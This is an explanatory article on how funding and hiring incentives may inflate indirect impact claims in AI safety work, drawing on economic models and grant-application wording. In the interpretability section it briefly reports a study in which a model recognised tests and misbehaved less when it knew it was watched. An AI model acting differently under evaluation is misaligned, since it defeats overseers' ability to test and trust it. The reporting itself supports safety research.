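# Grant, hiring and promotion incentives to inflate indirect impact in AI safety work

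## How AI safety work is paid for and what an indirect impact claim is

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, whether through misuse, accident, or a system pursuing goals nobody intended. It includes laboratory research on AI models, drafting laws and standards, and training people to do either. Little of it has paying customers, so foundations, governments, universities and AI companies fund it. They have to choose what to support long before anyone can tell whether the work made the world safer.

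People who want a grant or a job explain how their work will help. Some point to a direct result, such as a method that catches a dangerous model before release. Others make an indirect impact claim, which is a claim that the work will reduce risk through what other people later do. For example, officials might write a rule, newcomers might take up research, or executives might delay a product. Such claims are often reasonable, but they are hard to check, and the people who make them usually need the money. This raises the suspicion that a persuasive claim is more likely to win funding or a job than an accurate one. Inflation means stating a larger or more certain impact than the evidence available to the speaker supports, whether or not the speaker knows it. How common inflation is remains an empirical question.

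### Who pays

By far the largest private funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It plans to allocate about $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory of the field's donors. Its grantmakers, the staff who investigate projects and recommend which to fund, find most grants through their own research but also publish open calls. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) on technical safety listed 21 research areas. Applicants started with a 300-word pitch, and the grants on offer typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million, for anything from computing bills to a new professor's laboratory.

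Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, an 80,000 Hours career guide that draws on interviews with grantmakers, says that when a donor makes the final decision, the applicant must persuade a grantmaker, who must then persuade the donor. It adds that the donor typically knows less about the field than the grantmaker and cares more whether a grant is exciting. (Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and once employed the guide's writer.) The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and, since 2026, from Moskovitz, and relies on part-time recommenders to judge applications.

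From 2017 until August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made smaller grants, many of them to individuals with an early-stage idea and no introduction to anyone. Its managers mostly did safety work of their own and judged applications on the side. They occasionally published grant write-ups, which explain why a funder made a particular grant. One manager wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that many of the grants the team had liked best, including grants to individuals and to work close to policy, were also the riskiest legally for the charity that housed the fund. The charity's grantmaking arm has since opened a successor, which its staff describe in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* as covering technical safety, governance and field-building, meaning work to increase the number, skill or coordination of people in AI safety. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that is also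 new to grantmaking, took over Coefficient's funding for career changers in September 2026. Such funding includes upskilling grants, which let a person study or practise in order to do safety work later.

Governments also fund AI safety work. In the United States, two federal research agencies run AI Forge, which offers university-led teams about $1.5 million for a year's work. Britain's AI Security Institute has a pooled fund of over £27 million, whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Universities pay academic salaries, but their researchers rely on outside grants for much of their other funding. AI companies employ safety teams directly, without grant applications, so they matter more than any list of grants would suggest. Their managers decide whom to hire, which projects to staff and whom to promote, and an employee may give them the same reasons that an applicant gives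 a foundation. OpenAI is also tied to a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in the company. As of November 2026, safety researchers had no way to apply to the foundation for funding.

None of these funders can look up how a past grant changed the level of risk. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* profile says that impact in this field is hard to measure, and gives this as a reason for donors to leave the choice to specialists. According to 80,000 Hours, these specialists use fewer numerical estimates than grantmakers in some other causes. They rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, colleagues' opinions and the results of similar grants. They also call people who have worked with the applicant, since applicants may skew the information they supply.

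### One project, four defences

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing by examining its internal activity, not just its output. Their work is a convenient example because they have argued publicly for years about what it is good for.

Interpretability research has produced at least one clear practical result, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) by Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour, the rate had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. A team under Jack Lindsey found the pattern of internal activity that went with recognising a test, subtracted it, and saw misbehaviour return at roughly 8%. Two researchers might, for example, ask a fund for a year's pay to build a better detector of such patterns.

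They can defend the project by its result, which is a claim of direct impact. If the detector works, a company can run it before release and catch a model that behaves well only when it is being tested. Someone else still has to use the detector, but the claim depends on whether the tool works, and a trial on models with known flaws would show that within months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar move by Anthropic's own team, towards research likely to affect safety work at once or within 6 to 18 months. Direct claims can also mislead if nobody sets a proper test. Nanda and colleagues concluded that "it is easy to fool ourselves when doing research" after spending much of 2024 on a technique called sparse autoencoders, improving scores without being able to say what they meant in practice.

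If the detector fails, the two researchers can still say that the project trained them and that their published code will draw others into the field. This is the field-building rationale, and it may well be true. The field will need researchers over the next decade, people learn research by doing it, and interpretability does attract beginners. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), a critique of the subfield, reported that 14 of the 16 final projects at one advanced training programme were about interpretability. After rejecting most other arguments for the work, it tentatively named outreach as the best one left, but added that the recruits would probably do more good working on something else.

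The policy rationale for safety work is that it can influence government and industry norms. Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) lists 19 arguments, including that regulators can write more effective rules if tools exist to audit a model, and that an example of a model that seems safe but is deceiving its makers would make it easier to agree on a slowdown. Both are plausible, since a rule is weak if no inspector can check it, and officials respond to demonstrations. Some teams are open about this purpose. On the page for its *Frontier Red Team*, which tests what AI systems can do, Anthropic describes turning technical findings into evidence for decision-makers.

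Finally, the project may lead to a job. A researcher who has built a good detector could join an AI company and influence it from inside. Amodei, who has an interest in this argument as head of Anthropic, writes of AI development in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." Insiders also see new systems early, and Anthropic (2026) has restated its long-held view that effective safety research needs close contact with the most advanced models. The argument holds if the newcomer makes decisions that another hire would not have made, and those decisions change what the company does. Joining can backfire if the newcomer's work mostly speeds up the product.

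All four defences could be true of the same project. But the indirect ones can still hold if the detector fails, and each takes longer to test. Researchers disagree about whether it is good to hold several at once. Nanda thinks it is better to have many possible benefits in mind than to reason backwards from one fragile plan. But *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that a project with many aims serves each of them badly, and that anyone who cares about, say, recruitment should work on recruitment.

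### Chains and comparisons

A theory of change is the stated chain of steps from a piece of work to its intended outcome. For the policy defence, the steps might be that the detector works, officials hear of it, they write a rule that relies on it, and companies comply. Funders like to see such a chain. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's managers say in *Our grantmaking process* that they are most excited by applicants with a concrete theory of change, though they will fund a vaguer case that looks good enough.

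Two honest people who differ only moderately about each step can differ greatly about the whole project. If one gives each of the four steps an even chance once the previous one has happened, the chance that all four happen is one in sixteen. If the other gives each step an 80% chance, that chance is about 41%, more than six times as high.

A project may deserve little credit even if every step in its claimed chain of effects is real. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant, hire or project. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who left a major AI lab and founded an organisation with Coefficient's seed money. Both had other offers, so they probably would not have founded it if Coefficient's decision had been slower. The grant evidently made a difference, but its size depends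 on the good the pair would have done in those other jobs, which nobody can observe. Joint funding can also lead to double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced that the research group had commitments from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, for both research and field-building. If every funder counted all of the group's work as its own achievement, each would be describing real work, but the total would be several times the good done.

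### Four explanations for a claim that proves too large

If a fund looked back after five years at a hundred indirect claims and found most of the promised benefits missing, one possible explanation is that the applicants lied, writing things they didn't believe. Elizabeth (2023), a blogger who has applied to the LTFF and two similar funders, described this temptation in *Grant applications and grand narratives* as an urge to "express far more certainty for far more impact than I believe."

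They may also have sincerely believed the claim and made an avoidable mistake. People who choose their work first and find reasons for it afterwards can easily overestimate its impact in good faith. *Impact stories for model internals*, by the organiser of a 2023 workshop, sets out an exercise to help researchers, many of them already excited about interpretability, think through what they were aiming for and why. The critic quoted earlier admits taking up the subject to reuse a mathematics background, "without asking too many questions." Neither case involves deceit or proves that the reasons found later were bad. But under the definition of inflation, even a sincere claim is inflated if the speaker's own evidence, fairly weighed, supported a weaker one.

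A third possibility requires no fault in any applicant. At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, managers score each application from −5 to +5 and approve those whose average passes a threshold, likely between 2.5 and 3. Suppose twenty projects all deserve a 2, and honest errors shift their scores by up to one point either way. With a threshold of 2.5, the fund would approve only projects it had overrated by at least half a point. Averaging several managers' scores reduces the errors, but the projects that pass will still tend to be the overrated ones. Similarly, a funder that takes applicants' estimates at face value will tend to select optimists, even if none of them inflates a claim. The effect is worse if scrupulous people withdraw, and Elizabeth's next impulse, after the urge to exaggerate, was to quit.

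The last explanation is honest uncertainty, in which case nothing has gone wrong. An applicant who gives a project a 10% chance of shaping a national law should fail nine times in ten. Funders who look for rare large successes, as the AI Risk Mitigation Fund says it does, expect many of their grants to achieve nothing. Uncertainty can also make impact claims too small. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, commented under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it is nearly impossible to name a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. If Ngo is right, some of the most valuable work will be undersold in this way.

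| Explanation | What the speaker privately believes | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Less than the claim | Private notes, anonymous surveys or bets give lower estimates than the application does |
| Sincere overestimation | The claim | Private and public estimates agree, but run too high across all applicants, and outsiders with the same facts arrive at lower ones |
| Selection of optimists | The claim | Estimates are about right across all applicants and too high among the winners |
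| Honest uncertainty | A small or wide-ranging chance, stated as such | Things that applicants call 10% likely happen about one time in ten |

Each kind of evidence is consistent with at least two of these explanations. Counting outcomes can show a shortfall but not what anyone believed, and rejected projects often never take place, so they can't be compared with the funded ones. Testimony such as Elizabeth's shows that the temptation is real but not how many people give in to it. Comparing successful proposals with failed ones shows what assessors reward, but not whether the proposals are accurate. Times Higher Education's *How to write a grant application?* (2022) covered a linguistic study of European Research Council applications in which a strong narrative style was associated with higher scores, but a proposal written in that style may still be true. Private forecasts come closest to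 distinguishing liars from the rest, but people who have convinced themselves of a number will give the same number in private.

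## Why rewarding claimed impact tends to inflate it: the economic models

Economists have long studied what happens when the person describing a project knows more about it than the person deciding whether to approve it, and gains from its approval. Four of their models apply directly to grants. These models describe managers, teachers and investors, but a grant applicant can take the place of any of them. They give reasons to expect problems even when applicants are decent people, and one model does so without anyone exaggerating.

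### Claims that cost nothing to make

Cheap talk is the economists' name for messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener can't verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, imagined a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The receiver knows what the sender wants and interprets the message accordingly. Crawford and Sobel proved that when the two want different things, the sender will in effect reveal only a range in which the truth lies. The closer their interests, the more the receiver can learn. (Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired a faulty proof in a corrigendum to the paper, but the theorem itself was correct.)

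Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, works through the simplest version. Suppose a project's value, θ, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The funder wants to make a grant of size θ, and the applicant wants one of size θ + b, where b is the applicant's bias. Each of them loses the square of the distance between the actual grant and the one they wanted. The applicant's messages then divide the scale into ranges, and the boundaries between the ranges follow the rule

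θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b

This makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b. With a bias of 0.1, an applicant can credibly send only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The funder responds with a grant equal to the average of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. An applicant whose project is worth exactly 0.3 would like a grant of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and so has no reason to prefer either message. Projects worth 0.35 and 0.95 get the same description and the same grant. If the bias falls to 0.01, the applicant can distinguish seven ranges. If it reaches 0.25, the applicant's messages carry no information.

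But many grant decisions are yes or no, and the applicant wants a yes whatever the project is worth. Wolitzky lists this among the cases in which the receiver learns nothing from talk. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives a hiring example, in which a firm asks candidates how good they are and they all say they are good. Comparisons can still be credible. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller who has two goods and doesn't mind which one a buyer takes says truthfully which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a researcher with two ideas could credibly tell a fund which is stronger, even if the fund shouldn't believe the researcher's claims about how strong it is.

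Strictly speaking, cheap talk leads to lost information rather than inflation. If claims have no direct consequences for the sender, words have no fixed meaning, and "transformative" can simply become the usual word for a decent project. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) gets inflation by adding a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. The penalty could come from random audits, the trouble of doctoring figures, or a dislike of lying. Almost every sender then claims more than the truth. The receiver expects this and discounts the claims, so a sender who told the truth would look worse than they are. Inflation increases as the penalty gets smaller. Because the scale has a top, the best senders cluster there and the receiver can't tell them apart. Kartik gives the example of stock analysts, who tend to recommend a company's shares too warmly when their firm also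 has an underwriting relationship with it.

### An exaggeration that everyone expects

Kartik's senders know the truth about themselves. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, a paper first written in 1982, described a similar trap for people who know no more about their own talent than their employers do. A manager's output in any period is

y = η + a + ε

where η is talent, a is effort and ε is luck. Employers see only the output, and they set future pay by their estimate of talent. By working harder, a manager could appear more talented. But employers can work out how much effort someone in that position will make, and they subtract it before judging. The manager "cannot fool the market", in Holmstrom's words, and yet can't ease off either, since a manager who worked less than expected would look less able. Holmstrom compares this to a rat race. Economists now call models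 of this kind signal jamming, a name that Holmstrom credits to Fudenberg and Tirole.

The same model applies to grants if exaggeration takes the place of effort. Suppose every applicant adds 1 to the value of their project, and the funder, knowing this, subtracts 1 from every claim. An applicant with a project worth 2 claims 3, and the funder correctly reads this as 2, so nobody is fooled on average. If one applicant with a project worth 2 honestly claims 2, the funder still subtracts 1 and rates the project below rivals that are no better, so this applicant has to exaggerate to be understood correctly.

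The analogy is imperfect because a manager's extra effort produces something and an applicant's exaggeration doesn't. A closer comparison is Holmstrom's remark that if education had no productive value, students would still work hard for better grades, and their work would be a pure waste for society.

The incentive is strongest for newcomers. Employers update their opinion of a worker after each result, and the less they knew before, the more weight they give the new evidence. Holmstrom concluded that young people will overwork to build a reputation and that the incentive fades as their ability becomes known. Heinsalu's (2018) corrigendum corrected some of the mathematics but left the results qualitatively the same. An unknown applicant for an upskilling grant is in the same position as the young manager, because the fund has little evidence to judge them by except the application.

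Holmstrom also showed that worries about reputation can affect which projects people propose. A cautious manager dislikes investments that would accurately reveal whether the manager has talent, and prefers those that could fail for reasons outside the manager's control. Similarly, a researcher who is anxious about the next grant may prefer a policy project, which could fail because of an election, to a detector that a trial might show to be useless. The researcher needn't write anything false, but the fund will receive more proposals for indirect projects. Holmstrom noted that people who know they are better than others think may instead welcome a risky test.

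### Time taken from the work

The models so far include only what an applicant loses by lying. But persuasive claims also take time to prepare, and Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examined what happens when a reward draws time from one task to another. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

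In the simplest version, a worker earns

w = αx + β

where β is a fixed wage, x is a measured result and α is the reward for each unit of it. The worker divides time between a task that raises x and a task that doesn't, and finds an hour of either equally tiring. If α is even slightly above zero, the worker will put every hour into the measured task. If the job is worthless without the other task, the employer does best to set α to zero and pay a fixed wage, even when the measure is perfectly accurate. This depends on the assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without extra reward.

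For a grant applicant, x is how convincing the application looks. If the two researchers with the detector have a week left before the deadline, they could call officials to ask whether any regulator would use such a tool, or they could polish the paragraph about regulators. The calls might reveal that nobody would use it, which would weaken the application, while polishing can only strengthen it. If they polish, they may sincerely keep believing a claim that a few calls would have shaken. Skipping the calls leaves the claim less well tested but doesn't by itself inflate it, because inflation is defined relative to the evidence the speaker has. But the claim is inflated if the researchers state it as confidently as they could have if they had made the calls and the answers had supported it.

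Holmstrom and Milgrom also described the opposite case, in which doing one task makes the other easier, so rewarding the measured task increases both. Researchers who have to write out a theory of change may notice a weak step and choose a better project, so a fund that rewards good theories of change may also get better research. The writing probably improves the research for some applicants and competes with it for others.

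A fund can't pay everyone a fixed wage, because it has to choose whom to pay. It could make longer grants, so that people write fewer applications. Or it could apply another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's results, that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. Applicants would then describe the work they plan to do, and the fund's own staff would estimate the work's impact.

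### Picking the highest of many estimates

The models so far concern applicants, but Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, studied the person who chooses. They proved that if someone makes unbiased estimates of several options and picks the highest, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate. High estimates tend to contain lucky errors, as in the earlier case of twenty equally good projects and a fixed pass mark.

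The size of the disappointment depends on how many options there are and how much they really differ. If three projects are all worth exactly 0 and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85. With thirty such projects, it will average around 2, according to a textbook by Russell and Norvig that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes. Real differences between the projects reduce the effect, but by less than Smith and Winkler first thought. If the true values of three projects are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 according to their 2007 correction, up from 0.22 in the original paper. The chooser still picks the best project 73% of the time, so the ranking is more reliable than the estimate.

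Their remedy, which they call disciplined skepticism, is to combine each estimate with what one would expect of such a project before seeing the estimate. If true values and errors both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the best estimate is

average + w × (claim − average)

where w is the variance of true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) A noisy claim gets a low w and moves the estimate only a little from the average.

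Suppose the true values of applicants' projects have mean 0 and variance 1, and each claim equals the true value plus an error. The error variance is 0.25 for direct claims, because a trial can soon settle them, and 4 for indirect claims. Two applicants each claim a value of 3. A funder who has heard that applicants are optimistic might halve every claim.

| | Direct claim of 3 | Indirect claim of 3 |
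|---|---|---|
| Weight on the claim (w) | 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 |
| Best estimate of true value | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Credit if the funder halves all claims | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error made by halving | 0.9 too low | 0.9 too high |

Halving both claims leaves the two applicants level, even though one project is probably worth four times as much as the other. The damage is greater across a large pool. If 1,000 people apply by each route and the funder supports every project with a credit of 1.5 or more, about 90 indirect projects will pass, worth about 0.8 each on average, but only about 4 direct ones, worth about 2.7 each. With the correct weights and the same pass mark, about 47 direct projects would pass and probably no indirect ones. The indirect projects win money they shouldn't because large errors produce more high numbers, not because anyone in this example has exaggerated on purpose. But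 an applicant who knows how rough the calculation was and still reports the 3 has claimed more than the evidence supports.

These figures assume that direct and indirect projects vary equally in true value, which may be unfair to indirect work. If a few policy projects change the law and most achieve nothing, their true values could have a variance of 16. With the same error variance of 4, w would be 16 ÷ 20, or 0.8, and an indirect claim of 3 should be credited as 2.4, the same as a direct one. However, a bell curve fits rare large successes poorly. The correction also raises below-average claims, so an applicant who makes one should get more credit than they asked for, especially if the claim is indirect.

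To find the right weights, a funder needs to know how far past claims were from the truth. Companies can learn this if they measure their results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) tested a correction of this kind at Meta and found that it removed more bias than existing methods. A fund that supports work on AI policy has few measured outcomes to learn from, so it must guess both variances. A commenter under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* raised the same problem with the remedy in general, saying it isn't obvious what starting expectation to use.

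### Selecting exaggerators and creating them

A funder can end up with exaggerated claims by selecting applicants who already exaggerate or by leading applicants to exaggerate. To see how selection works, suppose that half of the applicants with direct projects always add 1 to their claims, by temperament, and the other half never do. A funder who doesn't know this supports every claim above 2. About 19% of the exaggerators and 4% of the honest applicants will succeed, so roughly five winners in six will be exaggerators, even though everyone would have made the same claims if no money had been available.

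In the signal-jamming example, the funder subtracts 1 from every claim, whether or not the applicant has exaggerated, so even applicants who would rather be accurate add 1. All of them end up exaggerating, though the ranking of projects may be no worse than before.

Telling whether funders select exaggerators or create them would require following individuals. If funders only select them, a person's claims should be about the same in an application as in private notes, and shouldn't grow when money becomes scarce. If funders create them, the same person will claim more when more depends on it. The remedies differ too. A funder who is selecting exaggerators can keep records and discount people whose past claims were inflated. That does little about a habit everyone shares, which will last until exaggeration is no longer rewarded. Rewarding accurate forecasts addresses the habit, but can fail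 if the funder also uses the forecasts to choose the winners. Over time, selecting exaggerators can also create more of them, if newcomers read successful applications and copy their tone.

### Why indirect claims are easiest to inflate

Indirect claims take longer to test. Holmstrom found that reputation disciplines people less when they care less about the distant future and when results are weak evidence of ability. The detector's builders will have to report its test results in their next application. If they have promised a law within ten years, they may receive several more grants before anyone can tell that the promise failed.

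Credit for indirect results is also hard to divide among applicants, just as it is among joint funders. Holmstrom and Milgrom warned against strong individual rewards when people work partly in teams and nobody can assess each person's share. A dozen research groups could each claim a large part of the credit for a successful AI bill while reporting only true facts.

Indirect impact also has no agreed measure. If a detector catches 60% of the flawed models in a test, anyone who reports 90% is lying, but there is no such number for "raised awareness among policymakers". In Kartik's model, how much a lie hurts the liar depends on how far it is from the truth, and that harm must be small where nobody can say what the truth is.

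However, a funder who properly discounts indirect claims also reduces the reward for inflating them. With the weights from the table, adding 1 to a direct claim gains the applicant 0.8, while adding 1 to an indirect claim gains only 0.2. If the cost of exaggerating rises with the square of the exaggeration, applicants will inflate indirect claims more than direct ones only if the same exaggeration costs them less than a quarter as much. If a funder instead halves every claim, the gain is 0.5 for both kinds, and applicants will inflate indirect claims more if exaggerating them costs even slightly less. So the case for expecting more inflation in indirect claims depends partly on how crudely funders discount.

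### When the effect should be small

These models don't establish how much inflation there is in AI safety. The numbers in the examples are invented, and the models give no general values for an applicant's bias, the cost of lying or the size of honest errors. With some values, inflation would be negligible. There is also some evidence that people are more honest than the bleakest model implies. Kartik cites laboratory experiments in which senders conveyed more of the truth than cheap-talk theory predicts, and others in which people seemed to dislike lying for its own sake.

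Shared aims should help as well. An applicant who cares more about reducing AI risk than about getting this particular grant will want the money to go to a better project if one exists. Their bias, b, is then close to zero, and they can tell the funder nearly everything. This is a serious possibility in AI safety, where people often say they chose the work for its consequences. But it requires applicants to care more about the outcome than about their own salary, and to have no special fondness for their own idea.

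In theory, repeated dealings can also remove the problem. Holmstrom cites proofs by Radner and Rubinstein that long-term contracts can eliminate the losses from poor incentives if neither side discounts the future. Fama had argued that concern for reputation would often be enough without any contract. Holmstrom confirmed this only under narrow conditions: people are patient, their ability keeps changing so that they always have something left to prove, and output depends on ability in a simple way. An established laboratory that returns to the same fund every year with results comes closer to these conditions than a student who wants a single grant to study for six months.

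Even rare checks can deter exaggeration. If an exaggeration would bring in an extra $20,000 and the fund investigates one application in ten, exaggerating stops paying once getting caught would cost the applicant more than $200,000 in future support. In Kartik's model, senders come close to telling the truth as the penalty for lying grows. Evidence that applicants can withhold but can't forge also helps. If the fund assumes the worst about anything missing, applicants with good evidence will show it, and then those with fairly good evidence will have to do the same. A fund could ask for a letter from the official who supposedly wants the detector, which would confirm one step in the chain but not that a rule will follow.

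A fund can also ask someone other than the applicant. Wolitzky describes a case in which two people both know the truth and the receiver can respond to any disagreement between them in a way both dislike. Each will then tell the truth if they expect the other to. Grantmakers who call an applicant's former colleagues are doing something similar, but the colleagues may be the applicant's friends, and they probably know no better than the applicant what a regulator will do in five years.

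## What application forms ask and what applicants and grantmakers report

In 2023, three funds that supported AI safety work asked applicants similar questions about their impact. Lightspeed Grants, funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, asked "What impact will [your project] have on the world?" It also asked about the project's goal, the path to impact, and how applicants would know whether they had succeeded. The LTFF used identical wording. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked for the organisation's plan for "improving humanity's long term prospects for survival and flourishing". Elizabeth, who had applied to all three, collected these questions in *Grant applications and grand narratives* and argued that they push people to exaggerate.

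The funders probably didn't intend this. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Lightcone Infrastructure told applicants to give some basic information "in a plain way" and expected the form to take one to two hours.

### The wording since then

The LTFF stopped using its application form when the fund closed. *Closing the LTFF* reports that the fund's managers moved almost all of its applications, with applicants' permission, to Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders consider the same projects.

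The Survival and Flourishing Fund has changed its question about impact very little. Its *Org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020) required a "plan for impact" of one to three sentences, and the fund told applicants that a very short explanation was fine. It used the same words on a later form, the *Charity Funding Rolling Application*, which it has since replaced. In the 2026 round, an organisation that submits several projects must still give a separate plan for impact for each.

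On the later form, the fund also asked applicants to state, as percentages such as 60% or 80%, how confident they were that the organisation would spend the money as planned. An applicant could answer honestly without estimating the chance that the spending would reduce any risk.

On one undated form, the Meta Charity Funding Circle, a group of donors whose causes include catastrophic risk, asked applicants for the "reasons this grant is one of the most impactful opportunities". An applicant whose project is merely decent can't answer that truthfully. In autumn 2025 the circle told applicants that the form would in some cases be all the information a funder needed, so the written answer may decide the outcome.

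Answers to other questions are easier to check. In a supplemental application for its theme round on human self-enhancement, the Survival and Flourishing Fund asks applicants for a milestone they expect to reach within 12 months. However, the fund generally doesn't track what grantees do after a grant (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026), so missing the milestone may have no consequences unless they apply again. It also gives rejected applicants no feedback, so they can't learn whether they claimed too little or too much.

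### A small project and a large question

One of Elizabeth's projects was to give nutrition tests to vegans in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, to see whether there was a problem. Elizabeth thought this was more likely to produce results than vaguely specified research on AI, but it felt "small and sad" next to a question about the world. That feeling led first to the urge to exaggerate and then to the urge to quit. Elizabeth accepts that funders, like venture capitalists, are looking for rare, very large successes, but objects that the wording drives away or distorts some of the projects those funders would want.

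Some of the costs it lists concern who applies and who wins. People who don't mind lying are best at writing what a funder hopes to read. Underconfident people do badly, and a grantmaker can't correct for modesty in someone who never applied. Funders try to reach them by urging everybody to apply, which makes more work for assessors and wastes the time of people whose projects will never win. The question also puts off people who love the work for its own sake. A friend of Elizabeth's organised community events and was given plenty of encouragement to seek funding, but felt bad about justifying the events by their effect on human extinction. Elizabeth thought this a loss even for a funder who cares only about extinction, because competent people motivated by preventing it are scarce and others could take on some of their work.

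The question can also change the people who do apply. An applicant who learns to exaggerate will find it easier to lie later, though Elizabeth judged this effect to be modest. A commenter described a subtler version, in which people come to believe false things to justify the large claims they think they need. Elizabeth replied that rewarding grand visions too much both selects people with a poorer understanding of their projects and makes their understanding worse. The economic models distinguish these two routes to inflation, but we can't tell from one applicant's testimony which matters more.

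Projects can also grow during the application process. While applying to Lightspeed for money to review the research on stimulants, Elizabeth started adding a protocol for individuals to test which medication suited them. Elizabeth would have been glad for someone else to develop it but didn't want to, and removed it before submitting. The post attributes the expansion mostly to questions about what an applicant would do with more money, which are useful to a funder deciding how much to give.

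The last problem is that insiders know how little they can write and still get funded. Elizabeth once won a grant with a theory of change that said only that the project would improve how people in effective altruism reason. This suggests that applicants don't always need a grand story. But Elizabeth dared to write so little only because of knowing roughly how the judges thought, and because Lightspeed had promised to ask follow-up questions about unclear answers. An outsider with an equally good project might have padded the answer or given up.

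### Proposed changes to the form

Under several of Elizabeth's remedies, applicants would no longer have to argue the part of the case they know least about. A fund could publish a list of goals it already considers valuable, such as making safety researchers more productive. Applicants would then have to show only that their work serves a listed goal, not that the goal is good. For the detector described earlier, the researchers would argue that the tool will work and that companies could use it, and the fund would estimate, once for all such projects, how much risk falls when detection improves. Elizabeth would leave "increase awareness" and "grow the movement" off the list, because growth is useful only if one knows what the new people should do. She acknowledges that applicants might write to fit the list.

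Alternatively, someone else could make the case. The community organiser could say "I like doing this" and name a respected researcher who wants it done. Elizabeth also suggested letting applicants compare their project with one the fund has already supported, since "twice as good as that" is easier to judge than an effect on human survival. Even if that is easier to judge, it is no more trustworthy, because applicants want their own project to come out ahead.

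Smaller changes include dropping the words "on the world", replacing "impact" with "effects", and giving individuals a different form from large organisations. A friend proposed asking applicants why they want to do the work. Elizabeth worried that they would respond with a new grand narrative about how much they love the work.

The most precise proposal, which Elizabeth added after publication, is to ask applicants for their 5th, 50th, 99th and 99.9th percentile outcomes. An applicant has an even chance of beating the 50th percentile outcome and a 1% chance of beating the 99th. The detector's builders might answer that at the 5th percentile the tool doesn't work, at the 50th one company tries it, at the 99th most large companies use it before release, and at the 99.9th a law requires it. They could then mention the law without implying that they expect it. One commenter complained that funders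 of social enterprises instead want the best 1% of outcomes described as if they were almost certain. Another commenter had listed percentile outcomes on an application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but couldn't remember whether the form had asked for them.

Elizabeth wanted the answers to include both dreams and results that applicants could be judged for missing. The median allows such judgment. If a fund supports 40 projects and the applicants' medians are accurate, about 20 projects should exceed their medians. If only five do, the funded applicants as a group claimed too much, though they may have been optimistic and not deliberately exaggerating.

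Applicants' estimates of their 99.9th percentile outcome are much harder to judge. The LTFF made just over 820 grants in its whole existence, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. If every grant had come with an accurate estimate, fewer than one project would be expected to reach its 99.9th percentile, so the fund's entire record couldn't have separated accurate answers from inflated ones. Funders who look for rare large successes, as the LTFF's successor does, care most about the top of the range. If they chose projects by these estimates, applicants would have a strong reason to inflate them and little fear of being caught.

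### Three replies

Caleb Parikh, an LTFF grantmaker who had worked on the fund's form, replied in a personal capacity under the post. Parikh thought that most applicants read the question as asking about the expected consequences of their project, and Parikh saw little sign of grand narratives in their answers. Parikh knew of no earlier complaints about the question. Parikh was more worried that it might deter people who care about the work itself, but doubted that an open application form was the right way to find them. Parikh thought a fund could do better by deciding what it wants done and approaching people directly.

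Parikh had read far more applications than Elizabeth had written, so this is good evidence that most answers don't look grandiose, but weaker evidence that they aren't inflated. An applicant who writes "we expect" about a 5% chance is exaggerating a lot in sober wording, and a grantmaker can't spot it without knowing what the applicant believes. People who gave up on applying left no answers to read, and those who hope for another grant have a reason not to complain.

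A former grantmaker at Arnold Ventures, a $2 billion philanthropy, agreed entirely with Elizabeth and thought that such questions select people who are "good at bullshitting". They also worried that some of the most valuable discoveries, such as penicillin, came from people who weren't thinking about impact. Asked how else to choose, they described picking important problems, looking for talented people already working on them, perhaps in their spare time, and funding those who needed little besides money. This method removes the need for a persuasive story, but it favours people the grantmaker can find. Another commenter had already pointed out that liking the founder is an unreliable test.

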